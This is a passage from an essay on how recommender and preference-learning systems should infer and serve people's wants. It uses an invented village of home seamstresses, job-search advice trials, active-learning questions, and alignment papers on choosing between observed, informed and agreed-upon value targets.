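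People also differ in how much novelty suits them. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines a user's saturation point as the lowest level of exploration at which adding more stops helping that user, and finds that this point varies widely among users of the same system. Users with longer histories varied more, and some of them tolerated a great deal of exploration. The data were past film ratings and music listening, where a poor suggestion does little harm, whereas a job seeker can lose an evening to a hopeless application.

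### Asking a well-chosen question

Asking about an option costs less than offering it, and some questions are more informative than others. Suppose the platform assigns equal probability to the clerical job being worth 3 or −2 to a woman, with piecework worth 1 either way. If it asks her to choose between piecework and no paid work, the probability of each answer is the same under both hypotheses, so the platform learns nothing. If it asks her to choose between the clerical job and piecework, she would pick the clerical job 88% of the time if it is worth 3 to her and 5% of the time if it is worth −2. On average, her answer removes about 0.6 bits of the platform's one bit of uncertainty. Active learning methods calculate this expected reduction for many possible questions and choose the question with the largest.

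They can also target whatever earlier teaching missed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, the chance of a movement $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

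where $\phi_i$ measures one feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. If she paid no attention, $\beta_i$ is zero and any value of $\theta_i$ fits her movements equally well.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, because people who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady. It compares this variation with the variation simulated teachers produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it, and uses a language model to set aside features that don't matter for the task. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after this explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the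 test. Demonstrations given without guidance worsened it by 0.018. The effect is small, and the explanations always named the right feature, so this study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two movements. It starts by keeping what it learned about well-taught features, discarding what it learned about poorly taught ones, and assuming that irrelevant ones don't matter. It then picks the questions with the highest expected information. In simulation, this method beat the standard one by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a kitchen task where the teacher had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, both the adjusted starting beliefs and the explanations improved the result.

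In simulations with a single neglected feature, results with explanations that drew attention to it peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. A platform that asked only about office work could learn that a woman likes it, but not how much pay she would give up for it.

A careless search for variation would also miss the village's problem. A woman who has only ever sewn at home has no variation in her workplace or commute, so the learner would infer that she cares a great deal about both and that there is no need to ask her. To avoid this, the designer has to give the simulated comparison workers the same options the women really had. A simulated worker who could only work at home would show no variation whether she cared or not, so the platform would not treat the lack of variation in a real woman's log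 as evidence that she cares.

The wording of the question also matters. A woman asked "Would you take the clerical job?" may say no because of the long walk or because she expects the office to turn her down. Asking "If the office would hire you and the bus were free, would you take it?" gets closer to what she prefers, although people do not always do what they say they would. Questions are therefore more useful for choosing which offers to make than as a substitute for real offers.

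### Trials with job seekers and students

Several trials have told unemployed people about occupations they might not have considered. This information helps people who don't know about an option, but it would not help a woman whom the office refuses to hire.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer laboratory once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, half of them could use a new search page. When they entered an occupation, the page listed others that people often move into from it and others that need similar skills. Their searches broadened by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as they would otherwise broaden over three months of unemployment, and their job interviews rose by 44%. The gain came mainly from people who had been searching narrowly. Those who had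 already searched broadly narrowed their searches, perhaps because they took an occupation's absence from the list as a sign that it did not suit them.

*Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Dutch trial with 30,129 people looking for work in 21 occupations with poor prospects. The public employment service sent 20,125 of them a message about those prospects, with a list of suitable occupations that had better ones. Almost 80% opened it. Among the roughly 10,000 people who had no paid work and whose occupations had long-term problems, employment after 18 months was 5.2% higher for those who got the message, hours were 6.0% higher and earnings 6.4% higher. The message may have helped because, according to a survey before the trial, people were willing to consider other occupations but their guesses about where they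 could find work had almost no relation to the facts.

The Dutch list came from job changes that earlier workers had made. The researchers prefer this to a list based on people's searches, because people seldom search far from what they already know. In the invented village, though, past job changes have the same weakness, since no woman there has gone from sewing to clerical work. The platform would have to use women's job changes elsewhere, or compare the skills that the jobs need.

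An offer can also widen options by removing doubt. The University of Michigan's HAIL scholarship promised free tuition to high-achieving students from low-income families in the state. Most would have qualified for similar aid anyway, but they could not be sure before applying. Susan Dynarski and colleagues sent the promise to randomly selected students from this group and found that it substantially raised applications and enrolment. A recommender trained on earlier applications would have underestimated how much such students wanted to attend.

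### When widening changes little

Other trials had much weaker results. The Edinburgh trial found no sign that the extra interviews led to more jobs, though it was too small to detect a modest gain. *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022) later tested similar advice in greater Manchester with people who had been out of work for more than five years on average, more than half of whom had a disability. Among the 800 who used the search page, the share who found a job that lasted six months rose by 3 to 5 percentage points from a base of about 16%, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The effect was not significant when the roughly 600 people who never used the page were included. People who had been unemployed for 18 months or less did not appear to benefit. In the abstract of the published version, Belot, Kircher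 and Muller (2026) call the effects "large", which is true relative to the base but omits how uncertain they are.

Belot and colleagues review further trials in their Dutch paper. Behaghel and colleagues encouraged job seekers to use a system that predicts which firms will soon be hiring, and found small positive effects. Bächli and colleagues recommended occupations to 1,250 people, based on either their experience or their measured skills. Both methods tended to help people find work, but the effects were significant only for some groups, such as people leaving occupations that matched their skills poorly. Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested machine-learned recommendations in Sweden and found that they increased employment by only 0.6% after six months. Ben Dhia and colleagues found that online advice on where and how to search had very small effects or none.

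Food is the best-known case in which widening people's options had disappointing results. Poor Americans eat less healthily than rich ones, and there is strong evidence that a lack of supermarkets in poor neighbourhoods does not explain most of the difference. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that residents' diets became little healthier when supermarkets opened. Households that moved to places with healthier eating did not change much either. The team also modelled giving poor households the same products and prices as rich ones, and found that this would close only a small part of the gap.

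It doesn't follow that poor households simply like unhealthy food. Many residents had already been travelling to supermarkets further away, so the new shop mostly saved them travel and added little to their options. Even when poorer and richer households use the same shop, the poorer ones have less money and may have less time to cook. Tastes in food also form over many years, often in childhood.

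A null result therefore has several possible causes, which call for different checks:

| Why little changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The trial was too small | Jobs found in Edinburgh | Calculate which effects it could have detected, or run a larger one |
| The offer did not reach people | The job seekers in Manchester who never used the search page | Record who saw the offer |
| The option was not new | Residents who already travelled to a supermarket | Look at what people did before |
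| Another limit remained | A free bus from the invented village while the office keeps its rule | Remove both limits in some places |
| People prefer what they had, or their tastes change slowly | A woman who has sewn for twenty years | Repeat the offer after people have had time to try the alternative |

The last cause is the hardest to check. Suppose the women in the invented village have adapted and now value the clerical job at −2. About 3.5% would accept it, and there is a 34% chance that all thirty offers would be refused. If, after two years of seeing neighbours do the job, the women came to value it at 1, the same as piecework, 42% would accept it. A one-month trial would end before this change and record almost no demand for the job.

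But if the designer can explain every null result by saying that tastes need more time, no result can prove the theory wrong. The designer should therefore write down, before the trial starts, how long it will run and what result would count against the theory. Offering the same women the job at one month, one year and two years would show whether acceptance is rising. If acceptance stays flat while some of their neighbours are doing the job and talking about it, a settled taste for piecework becomes the better explanation.

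### What a single offer leaves out

A woman who has never worked in an office cannot judge the job well from an advert. Trying something can change what people will pay for it, as Pascaline Dupas found with a new type of bed net in Kenya. Households that had been able to buy the net at a large discount were willing to pay more for another one a year later, though they could have got used to the low price and refused. The woman would learn more from a paid trial month at the office than from a job offer with a one-day deadline. The trial would also help with the doubt that Baber describes, when people with good reason to expect nothing don't believe that an opening is real.

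She also has to be able to accept the offer. She may have to refuse a job she wants if wages arrive at the end of the month and she buys food by the day, if the bus fare takes most of the pay, if the last bus leaves before the office closes, or if her husband would beat her for going. A platform that logged these refusals as a taste for sewing would again be mistaking a constraint for a preference. It should record what the offer included and, when a woman refuses, ask her what would have to change for her to accept.

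### Too many people sent to the same jobs

Advice that helps a few people can stop working when most people get it. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested this with everyone receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark, about 92,000 people. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations on their personal page, some saw suggestions of other occupations, and some saw both. The share of people who got advice varied by region, as part of the experiment. Where less than half got it, the advised people's hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year. Where more than three-quarters got it, they did no better than people without advice, because they were competing with one another for similar vacancies. People without advice lost nothing, and may have gained from having fewer rivals.

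The size of the gain is less certain than the pattern, since Belot and colleagues cite 4% to 4.5% for the same trial. They expect less crowding in their own Dutch setting, because their message moved people towards occupations short of workers. They estimate from their model that for each extra job among the people advised, others lost a third of a job.

Crowding also distorts the data a preference learner uses. If the platform tells 20 village women about ten clerical vacancies and they all apply, each has a 50% chance. If it tells 200, each has a 5% chance, and many will sensibly stop applying, as in the French job-search model. The platform would then record falling interest in clerical work just as it promoted that work more widely. It could detect this effect by randomly varying the share of women it advises in each village, and reduce crowding by spreading its suggestions over several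 suitable occupations.

### Consent and protection

In the Manchester trial, Belot and colleagues told people about the academic study when they registered and asked to use their data. People could refuse and still use the platform. The company that ran the platform wanted as many users as possible to get the new advice, so 60% of users received it. Nobody had to follow the suggestions, and requiring people to do so might have defeated the purpose, since a study by van der Klaauw and Vethaak found that making unemployed people search more broadly can reduce their chances of finding work.

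A trial in the village needs more safeguards than this, because a poor woman risks more by taking part and finds it harder to say no. If her sewing orders come through the platform, she may think she will lose the next one if she refuses. The platform should tell her that she won't, and keep the people who assign orders from knowing who refused. It should tell her how long the office job will last and who will see her answers, and avoid sending messages about the offer that her family could read on a shared phone. If there are fewer jobs than women who want them, a lottery is a fair way to choose and gives the designer a comparison group.

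The main danger is that a woman gives up her sewing contract for a job that ends with the experiment. Before making any offers, the platform should get the office to guarantee the job for a fixed period and the contractor to agree to take her back afterwards, or set aside money to cover her earnings while she finds new work. If it can arrange none of these, it should use only questions and adverts and leave the value of the clerical job unknown.

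## Choosing what the learner should aim at

Suppose the trial in the invented village goes well. The office now hires village women, and the designer has learned what the woman who sews would choose. She values piecework at 1, no paid work at 0, and the clerical job at −0.5 because her taste has adapted. After a paid month at the office, she would value the clerical job at 2. No real designer would have such exact numbers, and even with them, the designer would still have to decide what the platform should show her. It could serve her current taste, the taste she would develop, or something other than taste.

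Researchers often leave this choice implicit. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They started from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly about training on human feedback, so their sample leans towards researchers who already work with preferences.

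### Five targets for one woman

The table compares five things the platform could aim at. The percentages come from the logit formula and the values above.

| Target | What the platform does for her | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | Sends sewing orders and no clerical adverts | The log of jobs taken | It treats the office's old rule as her taste |
| Choices corrected for access | Sends sewing orders first and a clerical advert lower down, since she would take that job 14% of the time | Records of who could have had which job, and choices by women who had both | It preserves a taste that the old rule helped to form |
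| Choices she would make with information and experience | Offers a paid month at the office, then puts the clerical job first, since she would now take it 67% of the time | Trials, or choices by similar women who have tried both jobs | Somebody has to decide how much experience is enough, and she may differ from the women in the trial |
| A standard agreed for the platform's role | Shows both jobs with their pay, hours and her chance of getting each, and leaves the choice to her | The agreed standard, and checks that the platform meets it | The people who negotiate it may leave her out or settle on something vague |
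| A minimum of goods and freedoms | Checks whether her income, health and safety fall below the minimum and, if so, looks for any way to raise them, perhaps better-paid sewing | Measures of her circumstances, whatever she chose | It may give her things she values less than their cost, and it offers no guidance once she is above the minimum |

If the office had kept its rule against village women, the second target would leave the clerical job without a score, and the third could only record that she might have liked it. The fourth would require the platform to tell her about the rule. The fifth would count the rule as a loss of freedom, even if she had no wish to work there.

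### The defence of observed choices

The main argument for following people's actual choices is that people know more about their own lives than designers do. The woman knows how the contractor behaves when an order is late, how a bus ride affects her back and who would look after her mother, while the platform has only her address and a list of jobs.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on a related argument from the Austrian economists, who held that a central planner could never gather and process enough information about what people want. The paper applies this argument to a hypothetical AI that would infer everyone's preferences and maximise the total, and predicts that such a project would instead end in a "tyranny of creator values". A designer in the capital who adjusts village women's recorded choices is also a small-scale planner.

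This argument is strong where the woman has experience. If she picks piecework over no paid work, a designer has little right to correct her. It is much weaker for the clerical job, because she has never worked in an office and the women in town know more about it than she does. It also supports letting her choose more than it supports inferring her wants from a log. Because of the inversion problem, a designer who claims only to follow behaviour has already made assumptions about what produced it.

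*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People generally know how they want to weigh price against quality in these tasks, and a wrong guess does limited damage. Such tasks include suggesting thread to a seamstress, but not deciding which occupations she hears about.

### What she would choose if she knew more

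Correcting for missing information seems less presumptuous than correcting someone's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when a person has her facts wrong, as when she doesn't know that the office is hiring. But if her values have adapted to oppressive surroundings, which Gabriel also warned can happen, more information may not restore her old values, and it doesn't show whether the system should follow the old values or the new ones.

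After the paid month, her new value of 2 may reflect what she learned about office work, or she may have adapted to the office as she once adapted to sewing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally to "laundered" preferences, meaning preferences that an analyst has corrected for bias, addiction or ignorance. The analyst has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and can't settle either question from the preferences themselves. If a week at the office would leave her value at −0.5 and a month would raise it to 2, the designer who sets the length of the trial also decides which job ranks higher.

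*Constructive Alignment* starts from the premise that systems will influence what people want whatever designers intend, so designers should govern that influence. It treats a person's preferences as something that changes over time, partly in response to what the system does and how it presents options. The system tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her short-term wants against her longer commitments.
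- **Reflective endorsement:** she should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not worsen factual mistakes that shape what she wants.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The last two give clear advice in the village. The platform should tell her that the office is hiring, and should keep sending sewing orders while it is unsure. Bounded influence is harder to apply, because it measures her preferences against those she would have had under some baseline policy $\pi_0$:

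$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is her preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is what the platform does, and $d$ is a measure of distance. Suppose the designer allows a distance of at most 1. If the baseline is the old platform, which sent only sewing orders, the paid month moves her value for the clerical job by 2.5 and breaks the limit. If the baseline is a life in which she always had both jobs and valued the clerical one at 2, sending only sewing orders breaks the limit, also by moving that value 2.5 from the baseline. So the choice of baseline determines whether the limit guards against the platform's influence on her preferences or against the effect of the office's old rule.

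The paper acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when existing preferences reflect discrimination, and that intervening may then be necessary to preserve a person's agency. It doesn't provide a rule for choosing another baseline. Reflective endorsement doesn't provide one either, because it depends on the preferences she has at the end. A platform could pass that test by keeping her sewing until she was content or by leading her to love the office. The framework is a sketch without experiments, and others would have to choose its measures and limits.

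### Standards that people agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aiming instead at the standards that suit a system's social role. It notes that people who rate chatbot answers often do something like this already, since they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would want it for themselves. It suggests that a good general assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps her make an informed decision when the options are hard to compare, respects her values while leaving them room to change, and avoids harming others. A job platform could use the same standard as good careers advisers, who tell clients about the jobs they could do and are honest about their chances.

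The paper proposes that everyone with a stake negotiate these standards, which in the village means the women, the contractor, the office and the platform. If they can't agree, it suggests using terms they would hypothetically accept, or letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. Neither suggestion helps the woman much, because somebody would have to guess which terms she would have accepted, and the contractor's own system would send her only sewing orders.

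Edelman and colleagues want systems to record people's reasons as well as their rankings. They call these records thick models of value and want both AI systems and institutions such as markets and regulators to use them. A log in which someone puts career before relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. For the woman who sews, a thick model might record that she wants to be home when her children return and to have money of her own. The platform could then suggest a clerical job with school hours, which it would not suggest based on her work history alone.

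Edelman and colleagues' main example is moral graph elicitation, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in deciding. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the method uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because people can think a process fair when it gives a poor answer, and those who expect little say in decisions may be easily satisfied. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with thick models.

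An agreed standard can also go out of date. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheap way to update one. The developer first learns a small set of shared reward functions $V$ from many people's comparisons, and describes each person $n$ by weights on them:

$$R_n = w_n V$$

Some of these personal reward models form a jury. When the AI has to make a decision, it proposes several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, the developer asks new people a subset of the original questions and fits only their weights, leaving $V$ fixed. If the jury includes everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ rounds, and values move by at most $\delta$ per round, old jurors add at most $(\omega - 1)\delta/2$ to the gap between the jury's values and the public's. With five rounds, that limit is $2\delta$, the most that values can move in two rounds.

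Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values she set by hand. The fitted models ordered pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time. The test was easy in one important way, because the simulated people's values varied only along the six dimensions already in $V$. In the village, if the original questions covered only kinds of sewing, the fixed functions in $V$ might be unable to represent a new interest in office work, and the follow-up questions would not cover it. The method also follows any change in preferences, whatever caused it. If women's tastes narrowed because the platform sent them only sewing orders, a new jury would vote for more sewing.

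### A minimum whatever she chooses

The fifth target doesn't depend on her preferences at all. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on the work of Sen and Nussbaum, who ask what people are able to do and be. They write what person $i$ achieves as

$$b_i = f(x_i;\, s_i,\, c_i)$$

where $x_i$ is her resources, including information, $s_i$ is the conditions of her society, $c_i$ is her own characteristics, and $f$ is the use she makes of what she has. Her freedom $Q_i$ is the set of every $b_i$ she could reach. The office's old rule belongs in $s_i$. A clerical advert adds to $x_i$, but while the rule stands it does not put the job into $Q_i$. A platform that aimed at $Q_i$ could therefore not count the advert as progress, although a platform scored on adverts shown would.

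London and Heidari hold that everyone has a claim to function above a threshold in each area of life, so high earnings would not make up for a workroom that ruins her eyes. They think real assistance must also advance plans that matter to the person, because otherwise help can become unjustified paternalism. They do not intend their model to run as software, and a platform that ran it would have to override people's own valuations, as the planner for the Kenyan springs would.

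### The charge of replacing her values

One objection to correction is that it replaces the user's values with the designer's. The designer may be young, urban and salaried, and may see sewing at home as something to escape. A model that discounts the woman's choices as adapted would make that opinion look like a measurement. There are three common replies, and each only partly answers the objection.

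One option is for the platform to offer alternatives without overriding her choices. If it adds the clerical advert and leaves the sewing orders alone, she can ignore the advert, so the designer's opinion does her very little harm. But the advert has to appear somewhere on the page, and people click more on what is near the top, so the designer still influences her choice. Offers also can't settle who gets something scarce, such as a place on a course that only one woman can take. And if her taste has adapted to having few options, she may turn down every offer.

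Another is to show her the inference and let her contest it. Edelman and colleagues want systems to store values in a form that people can inspect and challenge. The profile might read "You prefer sewing to office work", with a button to correct it. This would catch many errors about women who know what they want. It works less well for someone who has been told all her life that offices are not for her, because the profile agrees with what she has heard. They also note a related problem: in long conversations, it becomes hard to separate what users would have reported unprompted from what they accepted at the system's suggestion. The people who contest their profiles would mostly be those with time and confidence, as Elster conceded about public discussion. A neutral question, such as "Which of these jobs would you like to hear about?", avoids suggesting an answer to her.

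The last option is to let affected groups set the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, partly because they know more about it. In the village, however, the group might include the contractor and the women's husbands, and the women themselves might agree that office work is improper. The result can also depend heavily on the voting rule. In Freedman's simulation, juries drawn equally from the three centuries voted on responses to a question about gender equality. When each juror voted for one response, the sixteenth-century jurors' favourite won most often. When a points system counted jurors' full rankings, the twentieth-century jurors' favourite did. Freedman warns that whoever picks the jury, the questions and the voting rule makes value judgements, and that the process could look democratic but produce an unrepresentative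 result.

These weaknesses suggest that a designer should require more evidence for some interventions than for others. They don't make observed choices a safe default, because the old platform also imposed the office manager's values on her.

### Weighing the two errors

A platform can be wrong by acting on a want she doesn't have, or by failing to act on one she does. Let $p$ be the chance that she wants the clerical job and could get it, $L$ the loss from acting if she doesn't, and $G$ the loss from not acting if she does. Acting is better on average when

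$$p > \frac{L}{L + G}$$

The table uses invented losses, measured in hours of her working time.

| What the platform could do | Loss if she doesn't want the job | Loss if she does and the platform holds back | Acts if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a clerical advert below the sewing orders | 10 seconds of reading | 1,000 hours, because she never hears of the job | 1 in 360,000 |
| Move the advert above a sewing order | 10 hours, because she misses the order | 200 hours, because she has a one in five chance of overlooking the advert lower down | 5% |
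| Stop sending sewing orders | 1,000 hours of lost work | 10 hours spent reading orders she doesn't want | 99% |

The thresholds differ so widely because, if she wants the job, an offer already gives her nearly all the benefit. Taking away the sewing orders adds almost nothing, and does great damage if the designer is wrong.

Very weak evidence can justify a platform in adding an option. The misspecified model wrongly predicted a 1% take-up, but even that is thousands of times higher than the threshold for showing the advert. So part of the old platform's mistake was to rank by predicted choice without considering the consequences of each error.

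Five hundred extra adverts would take her 83 minutes to read and would bury the sewing orders, so the platform should add a few at a time, starting with those where $p \times G$ is largest. If the office still refused village women, or if her husband would punish her for looking, an advert could do her far more harm than the loss of ten seconds. Each advert should therefore include her real chances of getting the job, and the platform should let her look for such jobs privately.

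**Re-ranking.** Moving options up or down requires evidence about her, or about women like her who had a real choice. With her present taste, $p$ is 14%, which is high enough to move the advert up under these numbers. If the sewing order were worth 50 hours, the threshold would be 20%, and 14% would not be enough. A designer who can't estimate these losses should show the two kinds of job side by side or let her choose the order.

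**Asking.** A question is worth its cost when the expected loss from acting without an answer is larger. A perfect answer saves at most

$$\min\big(p\,G,\ (1-p)\,L\big)$$

Suppose a question takes a minute. The platform should show an added advert without asking, because the answer can't save more than ten seconds. For the higher position, the answer could save up to 8.6 hours when $p$ is 14%, so the platform should ask, but only once about each kind of job. It should always ask before stopping her sewing orders, because even if the designer were 99.5% sure that she wanted to leave sewing, asking would save five hours on average. These figures are upper limits, since her answers may be imperfect for all the reasons that her choices are.

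The calculation changes when helping one person takes something from another. Suppose the district pays for 20 nursery places in the village, and the designer recommends moving them to town because she expects mothers to want office work. The mothers who use the places have said they want to keep them in the village. If the designer is wrong, women who sew lose their income and some children may go unsupervised. If she is right, the benefit may go to different women. No estimate of $p$ shows how to weigh one family's loss against another's gain, so a preference learner should not move the places based on its inference alone. The district could add places in town, or ask both groups and move a few places as a reversible trial.

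Sometimes a public body has to reallocate resources against people's wishes. A health programme may have to give a nurse's time to a sicker patient, although a healthier one asked first. That decision should rest on an agreed standard or minimum rather than on a theory that the healthier patient didn't really want the nurse. A named authority should be answerable for the decision, and there should be a way to appeal it.

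If the woman reads about the clerical job, tries the paid month and still prefers to sew, the platform should move the advert down and perhaps show it again when something changes, for instance when the hours improve. If she asks it to stop showing the advert, it should. Some women who ask this might have changed their minds later, so the platform should keep the clerical jobs searchable.
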